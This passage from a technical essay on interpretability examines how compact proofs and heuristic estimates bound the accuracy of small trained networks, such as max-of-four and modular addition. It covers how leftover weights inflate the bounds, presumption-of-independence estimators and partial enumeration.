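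The scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number being scored. This table is the product of four learned matrices: an embedding of the last number, a query matrix, a key matrix and an embedding of the scored number. In the units used below, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score.

A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple tables, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and by a strength called a singular value. Across the networks, the score table's first singular value averages about 7,800 and its second about 13. Their ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. In the first simple table, the column is almost constant and the row rises steadily, so the score depends on the size of the scored number and hardly at all on the last number.

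The table has at most 31 other singular values. Even if all were 13, their squares would make up less than 0.01% of the sum of the squared scores. In the main modular addition network of Yip and colleagues, the leftover can be up to 4% of the variance for most neurons.

### Proofs with fewer cases

Brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof, called "cubic", checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because softmax produces a weighted average, a network that gives the right answer on all the simple sequences built from a given sequence's numbers also gives the right answer on that sequence. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. For sequences of 20 numbers, where brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, the same proof guarantees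 88.4% in under two minutes.

Proofs that need less computation go through pairs of numbers instead of triples. They group together all numbers that are far enough below the largest and assume the most harmful one in the group. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2% even if the prover computes the score table exactly, so the leftover does not cause that loss.

The leftover matters once the prover also avoids multiplying out the four matrices. The number of operations needed for the full product grows with the square of the number of possible inputs, which is 64 here but tens of thousands in a language model. In this small network, the shortcut raises the published operation count from about 2²¹ to about 2²².

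### From 1.85 to 97

The prover avoids computing the full product by splitting each matrix into its strongest directions and a leftover. Gross and colleagues took two directions from each embedding and one each from the query and key matrices. Multiplying the parts gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Of these, 35 contain at least one strong direction and take little compute to calculate exactly. The prover has to bound the other one, which is the product of the four leftovers.

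Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax weights, so the prover needs only the largest difference between two entries in the same row. Gross and colleagues calculated this difference in several ways for one network. The last column divides each result by 7 to convert it into steps between neighbouring numbers.

| Method | Bound on the difference | Equivalent in steps |
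|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and find the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply everything out and double the largest entry | about 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product and bound the last multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound every multiplication separately | 97.06 | 13.9 |

Gross's Topos Institute slides, *Compact Proofs* (2024), give 1.8, 2.0, 5.7 and 97 for the same results. Doubling the largest entry saves no work, because finding that entry already requires computing the full matrix product.

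The growth comes from lost cancellation, as with the slope bound for p = 59. Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 terms with mixed signs. If the terms are random, adding their absolute values gives about four times the typical size of the sum. Bounding one multiplication this way raised the result from 1.85 to 5.67, a factor of 3.1. Bounding all three raised it by a factor of 52, or about 3.7 per multiplication.

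A more common method multiplies the matrices' largest singular values, each of which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this arguably the most popular bound of its kind for large networks, but warns that it can be far too conservative. For the four leftovers, this method gives 43, while multiplying them first and then taking the largest singular value of the product gives 10.7.

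The product of singular values is too high because the direction that one matrix stretches most is usually not the one that the next matrix stretches most. In Virmaux and Scaman's analysis in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), each activation layer lowers the true stretch relative to the product by a factor of about π if the directions are random and each layer has one dominant singular value. A prover can't assume this reduction, because *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the directions in real networks are not independent across layers.

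The bound of 43 is tighter than the bound of 97, but it requires the singular values, which take more than one pass through the weights to compute. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes only one pass but gives a bound of 2,732. The bound of 97 is about 28 times tighter than that and takes a similar amount of computation.

The leftovers look mostly, but not entirely, like noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random values of the same size, the largest difference averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the actual 1.85. They suspect that training allows larger errors for larger numbers, because a large maximum tends to exceed the second-largest number by more.

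### Two ways to tighten the bound

The bounds of 5.67 and 97 already use what Gross and colleagues call the "max row diff" trick. For a row of numbers a and a matrix B, the largest difference between two entries of the product aB is at most

Σₖ |aₖ| · (largest entry in row k of B − smallest entry in row k of B).

Suppose a = (2, −1) and B has the rows (3, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 2). The product is (2, 0, 2), so the largest difference between its entries is 2. The trick gives an upper bound of 2 × (3 − 1) + 1 × (4 − 2) = 6. A prover who used only the largest absolute value in each row would bound the absolute value of each entry by 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the difference by 20.

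The trick helps because it ignores any amount that all entries in a row of B share, which cannot affect a difference. It also takes little compute, since the prover finds the range of each row of B once and reuses it for every a. It still misses the cancellation between the two rows of B, so it gives 6 instead of 2. For a longer product, the prover applies the trick repeatedly and misses more cancellation each time.

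The "mean+diff" trick deals with sums whose parts share a variable. Suppose the margin against a wrong answer is f + g, where f depends on the last number and the wrong answer, and g depends on the largest number and the wrong answer. Checking every combination of the three would take too long. Here is a case with two wrong answers, A and B, and two possible values for each part:

| | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
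|---|---|---|
| Possible values of f | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 |
| Possible values of g | −8 or −7 | 2 or 3 |

The true margin is never below 1. Minimising f and g separately gives −1 − 8 = −9, because the minimum of f comes from answer B and the minimum of g from answer A. With mean+diff, the prover first replaces f by its mean for each wrong answer, 10 for A and 0 for B. The smallest sum is then 2 for both answers. The values of f fall at most 1 below their means, so the margin is at least 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the true minimum here. The method works well if f varies a lot between wrong answers but little with the last number. The connection that bypasses the attention head roughly fits this description, since it mostly favours large answers whatever the last number is.

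### The effect on proved accuracy

The accuracies below are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.999 |
| Cubic | 0.953 |
| Pairs of numbers, exact score table, with mean+diff | 0.702 |
| Pairs of numbers, exact score table, without mean+diff | 0.349 |
| Low-rank attention, with the tricks | 0.675 |
| Low-rank attention, singular values only | 0.284 |
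| Every attention matrix bounded separately | 0.316 |

With the tricks, avoiding the full product lowers the accuracy bound by less than 3 percentage points. Most of the improvement from 0.284 to 0.675 probably comes from mean+diff, since leaving it out has a similar effect even when the score table is exact.

Bounding every matrix separately gives a bound of 0.316 in Gross and colleagues' results, which is clearly above zero, although they write that this approach leads to a trivial bound. An allowance of 97 corresponds to about 14 steps, so the proof can still cover sequences whose largest number is far enough ahead of the others. By a simple count, the largest number leads by at least 14 in 40% of sequences and by at least 17 in 32%. The lead must exceed 14 by a few steps because the largest number must also receive enough weight to determine the output.

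Networks whose first singular value is larger relative to the second tend to have tighter bounds. The relation is clearest for proofs that bound the leftover by its largest singular value. For these proofs, the ratio of the first two singular values explains 41% of the variance in the proved share of the true accuracy (R² = 0.41), and a ratio higher by 100 goes with a share about 2 percentage points higher. For longer sequences or a larger range of numbers, R² lies between 0.22 and 0.42. Part of this correlation is due to how the bound is calculated, since it depends directly on the leftover's largest singular value.

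### What carries over to modular addition

Modular addition networks also multiply several matrices to produce the input weights uᵢ(a) and the output weights vᵢ(c). If a prover splits each matrix into waves and a leftover and bounds the leftovers separately, the errors will grow in the same way. Multiplying out the matrices on each side of the ReLU avoids this but takes more than one step per weight. Gross told Filan (2025), in the podcast interview *40*, that such products are practical to compute even in large networks. A non-linear step between the matrices is a harder problem, he said, because the prover must then consider all the ways it might act.

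The four matrices behind the score table have no nonlinear step between them, so the prover can always multiply them together to get the exact answer, 1.85. A modular addition network has a ReLU between its matrices, and the prover can multiply through only the ReLU's linear half, as in the 59 × 59 table described earlier.

The max row diff trick is valid for the output weights because only differences between logits matter. It would help little, though, because a cosine is centred on zero and has no shared amount to remove. The worked example already used a tighter bound that depends on how far the wrong answer is from the correct one.

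Mean+diff conflicts with the symmetry that shortens the proof. Suppose the connection that bypasses the neurons favours some answers c regardless of a and b. The prover could add the connection's average effect for each c, but this effect depends on c itself and not just on its distance from a + b. Each of the 30 classes would then split into 59 cases, one for each correct answer. The total would be 1,770 cases, which is the number of input pairs when (a, b) and (b, a) count as one.

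The two tasks also differ in how quickly the proof fails as the allowance grows. In the maximum-of-four network, the difference in scores grows with the lead of the largest number, which can be up to 63 steps, so a large allowance makes the proof fail on inputs where the lead is small but not on the rest. Modular addition has no such easy cases. In the calculated example, the proved accuracy is zero once the allowance is too large for the pairs with a = b.

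## Treating the leftover as random instead of adversarial

The proofs so far assume that every neuron's leftover has the sign that does the most damage. If the leftovers in different neurons are unrelated, most of their effects cancel. A 4% leftover could shift a logit by 87% of its ideal amplitude in the worst case, but with this cancellation it typically shifts the logit by less than 9%.

### Worst-case and typical errors as the network widens

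In the calculated example for p = 59, suppose the four frequencies share 512 neurons equally, so that each has N = 128. Each neuron then counts with a width of 2π/N in the numerical integral. If the leftover changes the activation of neuron i by δᵢ, it changes the frequency's logit for the answer c by

(2π/N) Σᵢ δᵢ cos(2πkc/59 + 2φᵢ).

In the worst case, every δᵢ has size r and the same sign as its cosine. The sum then grows in proportion to N, which cancels the N in front, so the logit still shifts by 4r however many neurons there are.

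Now suppose that the δᵢ are independent, with mean zero and root-mean-square size r. For independent errors the variances add. The average of a squared cosine is ½, so the sum has a variance of Nr²/2, and the shift in the logit has a standard deviation of

(2π/N) · r√(N/2) = 2πr/√(2N).

This falls as one over the square root of the width. The table gives both results for r = 0.144, as percentages of the ideal amplitude. These and the other figures for p = 59 in this section are original calculations.

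| Neurons per frequency | Worst-case shift | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 87% | 17% |
| 128 | 87% | 8.5% |
| 512 | 87% | 4.3% |
| 2,048 | 87% | 2.1% |

The typical shift is even smaller if we count only the neurons that ReLU leaves active, about half of them. With 128 neurons per frequency, it is 6.0% when a = b. For other pairs it is about 4.3%, because each neuron averages two unrelated leftovers.

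The same assumption gives an estimate of the accuracy. The smallest margin in the example, at a − b = ±4, is 0.34, or 0.23 in the units of the integral. Random leftovers lower it to about 0.18, because a neuron near its threshold passes on positive errors and blocks negative ones, which blurs the weaker signals. The remaining random error has a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the margin is more than three standard deviations above zero, and each of the two closest wrong answers has roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of beating the correct one. Over all 3,481 pairs, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.1. For a leftover of the same size, the worst-case proof guaranteed 0% accuracy.

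### What random-phase theorems prove

Recent theory uses this kind of cancellation to prove that networks can add, but it treats the phases as random and assumes perfect waves with no leftover. The theorem in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers a network of D neurons. Each neuron has separate input weights for a and b, two independent random phases, and an output phase equal to the sum of those two. The argument below is for one fixed pair of inputs.

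1. A neuron of frequency k contributes 4/(3π²) · cos(2πk(c − a − b)/p) on average to the answer c. For a wrong answer, the cosine is at most cos(2π/p). The correct answer therefore has an expected lead per neuron of at least Δ = 4/(3π²) · (1 − cos(2π/p)).
2. Every contribution lies between −2 and 2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, then limits the chance that an answer's average contribution strays from its expected value by Δ/3 or more. That chance is at most 2exp(−DΔ²/72).
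3. There are p answers, so the chance that any of them strays this far is at most 2p · exp(−DΔ²/72). If none does, the correct answer still leads by at least Δ/3.

The failure bound tends to zero as D grows, but very slowly. For p = 59, Δ is about 0.00077, and the bound falls below 1 only once the network has more than about 590 million neurons. Much of this requirement comes from step 1, which allows every neuron to have the same frequency and so the same near miss. If the neurons are split equally among frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the same steps give a bound below 1 at about 68,000 neurons.

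Far smaller networks work in practice. The networks that Swaroop built from exact cosines averaged 37% accuracy with 64 neurons and 99.9% with 384. The variance of a neuron's contribution explains the difference better than its range does. Swaroop shows that the mean square of the contribution is exactly ¼ for every answer, which gives a variance of

¼ − (16/(9π⁴)) · cos²(2πk(c − a − b)/p).

The variance per neuron is about 0.23 for the correct answer's logit and at most 0.25 for a wrong answer's, so all the logits are about equally noisy. Over N neurons, the correct logit has a mean of about 0.135N and a standard deviation of about 0.48√N. Its mean is therefore 2.2 standard deviations above zero with 64 neurons and 5.5 with 384.

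Neither result certifies a trained network. In both, the probability is the share of phase choices for which the network would answer correctly. Once the phases are fixed, the theorem doesn't show whether the network answers a given pair correctly. Training also doesn't draw phases independently. The estimate of 0.1 mistakes can't certify a particular network either, because it averages over all the leftovers a network might have had.

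*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction in terms from statistical physics. An annealed average is over the choice of weights, whereas a quenched average, such as the accuracy of a trained network, fixes one network's weights and averages over its inputs.

### Estimates that presume independence

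A researcher can analyse a particular network without assuming the worst by using its actual weights and presuming independence only where nothing is known. Gross and colleagues suggested this approach for errors that have no visible structure. The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). The paper's default rule is that if nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the best guess for the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y.

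Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. Allowing for known relations, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the estimate agrees well with actual counts.

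The same rule gives N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is badly wrong because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues separate two sources of error. The true value may differ from the estimate by chance, or someone may later notice a relation that changes the estimate completely. The probabilities from such an argument cover only the first source. In the p = 59 example, the estimate of "0.1 mistakes" allows for unlucky leftovers, but not for the possibility that they are related.

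Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into a program called a heuristic estimator. It would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess that further arguments could revise. They list six properties a reasonable estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt for logical circuits sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. A valid argument could make even an ideal estimator's guess less accurate. For example, if A, B and C are each +1 or −1, the first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1, which is further from the true sum of −1 if B and C are both −1.

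The argument for accepting these weaknesses is that proof is too strict a standard. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that we often cannot prove that there is no hidden structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect otherwise.

### Tests on small networks

No published test seems to apply such an estimate to modular addition. The closest is Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), which estimates the accuracy of a network trained to find the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. The network has the same basic design as the maximum-of-four networks. It has about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to check one by one.

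The estimator multiplies out the network's weight matrices, so it has no unknown leftover in the weights. For every possible value of the largest number, it then tracks the distribution of each quantity from the attention scores to the logits. It stores a distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the values. Where several quantities combine, it treats them as independent, even if they depend on the same input number.

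The estimate took about three seconds and put the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer at 0.99992. The measured value was 0.99990. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, since a guess of 1 would have been almost as close. A harder test used 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight, which made many of them much less accurate. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, an error that a valid lower bound cannot make.

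Once a researcher gives up certainty, sampling also becomes an alternative. Running the p = 59 network on 1,000 random pairs would estimate its accuracy to within a few percentage points, with no understanding of the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore compared their estimates with sampling. They studied networks with random weights and estimated the average output over random inputs by tracking the means, covariances and more complex relations of the activations from layer to layer. At a width of 256, with the same computation and measured by squared error, their best methods were around 1,000 times as accurate as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as accurate with four. With eight layers, their most detailed version did worse than sampling.

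The method has the largest advantage for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. A heuristic estimate could therefore be more useful than sampling for a network that fails on very few inputs, which is a similar case.

The same study shows the effect of a wrong presumption. Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed the part of their method that handles a neuron's correlation with itself separately, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

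Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers used a handful of operations to estimate an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For a network with 32 weights, they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. For a network with 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3%, they identified approximately what several neurons compute, but they have no adequate way to handle the approximation error. They would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. The leftover is an unsolved problem for heuristic estimates too, even in a network with far fewer weights than the 60,416 numbers in the modular addition formula.

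### When training makes the leftovers related

The main objection to presuming independence is that training adjusts all the neurons together to reduce a single loss. In the networks Yip and colleagues studied, the neurons also share one embedding, so a deviation in the embedding affects many of them at once.

Even a weak correlation between neurons' errors matters in a wide network. If the errors that any two neurons of a frequency add to a logit have correlation ρ, the typical shift is √(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times as large as for independent errors. With N = 128, it rises from 8.5% of the ideal amplitude to about 13% for ρ = 0.01 and about 31% for ρ = 0.1. Adding neurons also no longer removes the error, since for ρ = 0.01 the typical shift levels off at nearly 10%.

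The second wave at twice the main frequency is a leftover of this kind. If it were random, it would typically shift a frequency's logit by about 5% of the ideal amplitude. But its phase follows the main phase, so its effects add up across neurons. For pairs with a = b, they lower the signal by about 28% at any width.

Once someone has found a relation, the estimate can include it. A researcher who knows about the second wave can add it to the idealised network and presume independence only for what remains. Christiano and colleagues illustrate such a correction with a small logical circuit that outputs 1 when two intermediate values differ. Each value is 1 with probability 3/8, so assuming independence gives a 30/64 probability that the output is 1. But the two values share an input, and the true probability is 16/64. An estimator that also tracks how often both values are 1 gets the right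 answer.

This reply depends on finding the relations that matter. ARC proposes to judge an explanation by how many bits of coincidence it leaves unexplained. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the 256 identical outputs count as 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits, including the bits for the explanation itself. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces the total to 23 bits. A large remaining surprise suggests there is more structure to find.

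Nobody yet has a reliable way to find the structure that makes a presumption of independence fail in a trained network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by an ARC researcher, argues that every such failure has a reason that could be given to the estimator as advice, but concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Structure in finished weights can in principle be too well hidden for any practical analysis to find, so the overview proposes recording it during training.

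Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. This seems to suit a modular addition network, with the waves as the structured part and the leftover as the random part. But the division can fail badly, as it would for Swaroop's networks trained on 30% wrong labels. The weights outside the waves made those networks' answers wrong, so an estimate that assumed these weights were harmless noise could have been off by more than 90 percentage points.

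## What the cases share, and how much must be enumerated again

The table compares the cases by what was left over, how the prover treated it and what came out.

| Case | Leftover | Treatment | Cost of the check | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated example, p = 59 | Stray input weights of a chosen size | Worst case | One pass through 30,208 weights, then 870 comparisons | 100% if the leftover is 0.04% of the variance, 0% if it is 4% | Accuracy of an invented network |
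| Trained network, p = 59 (Yip and colleagues) | Uneven and mismatched phases | Worst case, from the slope of a curve | One pass through the neurons | Error at most 48–70% of the average signal (measured: 3–5%) | Part of one layer's output |
| Second frequency, p = 59 | Wave at twice the main frequency | Structured | One more number per neuron | Leftover at which every pair still passes rises from 0.05% to 0.27% | Accuracy, as an estimate |
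| Group multiplication, S5 (Wu and colleagues) | Distance between real and idealised weights | Worst case, within norms measured for every pair | 0.75 s (brute force: 2.20 s) | At least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, about 0% for another 45 | Accuracy |
| Maximum of four (Gross and colleagues) | Product of four matrix remainders | Worst case, tightened by two tricks | About 2²² operations (brute force: 2⁴⁷) | 67.5% on average (true value: 99.9%) | Accuracy |
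| Random leftover, p = 59 | Stray input weights, 4% of the variance | Presumed independent | A short calculation | About 0.1 expected mistakes in 3,481 pairs | Accuracy, without a guarantee |

Only the S5 and maximum-of-four rows describe proofs about the accuracy of trained networks. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, because the leftover causes little of the shortfall in the maximum-of-four network.

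In all the worst-case rows, the prover did not account for errors cancelling. Whether the resulting error allowance ruins the proof depends on the size of the margin. The S5 verifier, which had the tightest accuracy bounds, also ran through every input pair again to measure its errors. The rest of this section works out how much computation that would take for p = 59 and 512 neurons. All the figures for p = 59 are original calculations.

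### What each extra pass recovers

A prover can check the network at three levels of detail. The last column of the table shows how far a 4% leftover can shift one frequency's logit, as a share of the ideal amplitude. The figures assume 128 neurons per frequency, two different inputs and leftovers unrelated to each other.

| Check | Multiplications | Shift in a logit |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the weights | about 30,000 | up to 96% |
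| Norms of the activations, pair by pair | about 1.8 million | up to 48% |
| Every logit (brute force) | about 105 million | typically 4% |

Weight norms alone give only the total size of the 512 leftovers at each input number, so the proof must allow for the leftovers at a and b reinforcing each other in every neuron, and for every neuron being switched on.

Checking each pair makes both assumptions unnecessary. The prover adds the two leftovers in each neuron and sees how much they cancel, which lowers the allowance by a factor of about 1.4. Leaving out the neurons that ReLU switches off lowers it by another factor of about 1.4. With another 1.8 million multiplications, the prover can also compute the correct answer's logit exactly.

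The norms still miss the cancellation between neurons in the logits of the 58 wrong answers, and only computing those logits recovers it. The first step up from weight norms takes 59 times as much computation and halves the allowance. The second takes another 59 times as much and reduces the shift about elevenfold. At a 4% leftover, even the pair-by-pair norms don't prove any pair correct, so the prover needs some of the information that brute force provides.

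### Enumerating only what the proof leaves open

The margin test shows which of the 30 classes of input pairs fail. The prover can run the network on those and rely on the proof for the rest. Running it on the 118 input pairs with a − b = ±e takes 118 × 512 × 59 ≈ 3.6 million multiplications.

Even that is more than necessary. A class fails the test if even one wrong answer comes too close, but the test has usually ruled out most of the other wrong answers, so the prover can compute just the correct logit and those still in doubt. The table shows both methods on the calculated example, with the computation required, as a share of brute force, in brackets.

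| Leftover's share of the variance | Failing classes ±e (of 29) | Cost of running them in full | Open comparisons (of 870) | Cost of settling only those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 17.8 million (17%) | 8 | 1.3 million (1.2%) |
| 0.2% | 9 | 32.1 million (31%) | 27 | 3.8 million (3.6%) |
| 0.4% | 16 | 57.0 million (54%) | 76 | 10.1 million (10%) |

Either way, the prover ends up with the network's exact accuracy instead of the 83%, 69% and 46% that the margin test alone guarantees.

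The number of failing classes the prover can run in full depends on how much computation it wants to save. Each one takes 3.4% of the computation that brute force needs. If preparation also takes three passes of 1.8 million multiplications, the saving reaches zero at 28 failing classes. To stay three times as fast as brute force, as the S5 verifier is, the prover can run at most eight. But Yip and colleagues aim for a number of steps proportional to the number of weights, and a single class takes 59 times as many multiplications as the network formula has weights. If a fixed share of the classes fails as p grows, the computation needed to run them in full grows as fast as the computation for brute force.

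#### Shrinking the open set first

Two of the earlier treatments reduce the number of cases to enumerate. One is the 59 × 59 table for the linear half of the ReLU, which takes 1.8 million multiplications to fill. Adding the table's columns for a and b then gives this half's share of every logit in 59³ = 205,379 additions. Going through every pair and every answer therefore takes little computation, and brute force takes much more because it does so for each of 512 neurons.

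The table halves the worst-case allowance. If its exact values don't change the margins much, the number of failing classes at a leftover of 0.4% falls from 16 to 5, and the total computation falls from 10.1 million to 3.3 million.

The other treatment moves a patterned frequency into the idealised network as a second wave. No class then needs enumerating until the unexplained part reaches 0.27% of the variance. Beyond that, the classes fail in quick succession, because the second wave makes them more alike. Partial enumeration therefore saves less work, since it saves most when a few classes are much weaker than the rest.

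#### A 4% leftover

At 4%, which is about the size of the input leftover in the main network of Yip and colleagues, neither the table nor the second wave is enough alone. With the table, 26 of the 29 classes still fail. A prover can do better by combining it with the pair-by-pair measurements:

1. Compute the linear half of every logit from the table (2.0 million operations).
2. Compute the correct answer's full logit for every pair (1.8 million).
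3. For every pair, measure the error in the absolute-value half of the activations, and use its norm to bound the wrong answers (1.8 million).
4. Compute the logits of the wrong answers that this bound leaves open.

After the third step, a wrong answer's logit can still be off by about 34% of the ideal amplitude at each frequency, but the correct answer's logit needs no error allowance. By a rough count, 150 of the 870 comparisons remain undecided, and settling them takes about 18 million multiplications. The total is roughly 24 million multiplications, between a fifth and a quarter of what brute force needs, and this gives the exact accuracy.

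This estimate uses the example's perfect output weights and evenly spread phases, so a trained network would leave more comparisons unresolved. It also assumes the leftovers are unrelated, but only to predict how much must be enumerated again. The prover measures the actual leftovers, so the proof would be valid even if that assumption were wrong.

#### The other networks

The same approach would suit the S5 networks. For the 55 that fit the explanation, the verifier leaves an average of 8.3% of the pairs unproved. If running those pairs takes a proportional share of the brute-force time, finding the exact accuracy would take about 0.75 + 0.18 = 0.93 seconds, less than half the 2.20 seconds for brute force. For all 100 networks, the average rises to about 1.84 seconds because nearly half of them need almost complete enumeration.

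Partial enumeration would not help with the maximum-of-four network. The proof leaves about a third of the sequences open, and running just 1% of all sequences would take over 300,000 times as many operations as the proof. Partial enumeration is useful where brute force is already nearly feasible, so it can't replace tighter bounds on the leftover weights in large networks.

### Making the leftover smaller before the proof

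In the calculated example, proving every pair correct without enumeration requires stray weights about a tenth as large as those in a 4% leftover. If the prover settles 76 comparisons by computing logits, the stray weights can be a third as large as those in the 4% leftover.

#### Longer training with weight decay

Yip and colleagues used weight decay at a strength of 0.01 for all 10,000 passes over the training data, yet most neurons in their main network still have a leftover of up to 4%. The pruning that He and colleagues saw under weight decay suggests that stronger weight decay might clean up the weights. But part of the leftover is the second wave, which widens the network's thinnest margins, so training may preserve it.

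The S5 networks give indirect evidence, since those with the same vector a throughout a circuit tend to have smaller weights. Wu and colleagues explain this heuristically. Earlier theory shows that a network with the largest possible margin for the size of its weights must have equal margins on all inputs, and that training with very weak weight decay approaches this maximum. A shared vector a is one way to make the margins equal. However, the link between a shared a and smaller weights is a correlation across finished networks, and it doesn't show that further training would repair a network that has settled into a worse solution. No published experiment seems to track an accuracy bound as training continues.

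#### Activations suited to waves

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replace the ReLU with a sine and prove that two neurons can then add any fixed number of terms modulo p without error. For two numbers, the neurons can compute the sine and cosine of 2π(a + b)/p, where the cosine is a sine with a bias of a quarter turn. With output weights sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p), the logit is exactly cos(2π(a + b − c)/p). There is no sum over phases to approximate and no factor that depends on a − b, so all 3,481 pairs form a single class.

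This network is exact, but for p = 59 the correct answer leads by a margin of only 0.006, so even a tiny leftover would make a proof fail. Eight neurons with the four frequencies of the calculated example would raise the margin to 2.11 for every pair. The input weights in that network are angles, and a worst-case proof would cover every pair if each angle is off by less than about 0.19 radians, nearly twice the spacing between neighbouring numbers on the circle. But brute force on eight neurons takes only 1.6 million multiplications, so such a small network hardly needs a compact proof.

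Training may not find these constructed weights. In Huang and Li's experiments, trained sine networks generalise better than ReLU networks with the same architecture and training budget. Their guarantees for learned networks hold with high probability over the choice of training examples. For constant width, the error bound shrinks roughly as √(p/n), where n is the number of training examples. With p = 59 and 80% of the pairs used for training, that is about 0.15 before constants and logarithmic factors, which is too loose to certify a nearly perfect network.

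Their lower bound for ReLU networks doesn't settle the comparison for this task either, because the minimum width it gives for adding m numbers, (m − p)/(p + 2), is negative when m = 2.

#### Fine-tuning towards the explanation

A more direct method is to continue training with a penalty on whatever the explanation doesn't cover. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues list fine-tuning as a possible fix for compounding errors, along with heuristic arguments and sampling. Gross told Filan in March 2025 that he was advising projects on whether fine-tuning could suppress a network's small, inactive noise enough to make proofs possible.

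*Evaluating Explanations* lists one such project in its references as a forthcoming 2025 paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, "Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation: Towards scaling compact proofs". No published version seems to exist as of December 2026, so it is unclear how much the leftover shrank or whether any bound improved.

Researchers can also train the explanation without changing the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* adds a penalty when training the crosscoder, so that a single feature accounts for most of each neuron's input. This shrinks the error term from features interacting inside a neuron. The largest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the network's activations. Raising the share to 80% increased that error by about 20%.

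After that first gain, the penalty moves error from one part of the bound to another, and the bound for the full model is still vacuous. But any bound obtained this way applies to the original network, because its weights have not changed.

Fine-tuning is different, because a proof about an altered network holds only for that network. To extend the proof to the original, the prover has to bound the difference between the two networks, which includes the leftover that fine-tuning removed. Someone who just needs a network that adds correctly can skip this step and use the altered one, but it can't be used to find out whether the original has a fault, because the alteration may have repaired it. Replacing the weights with pure waves repaired Swaroop's networks trained on wrong labels in this way.
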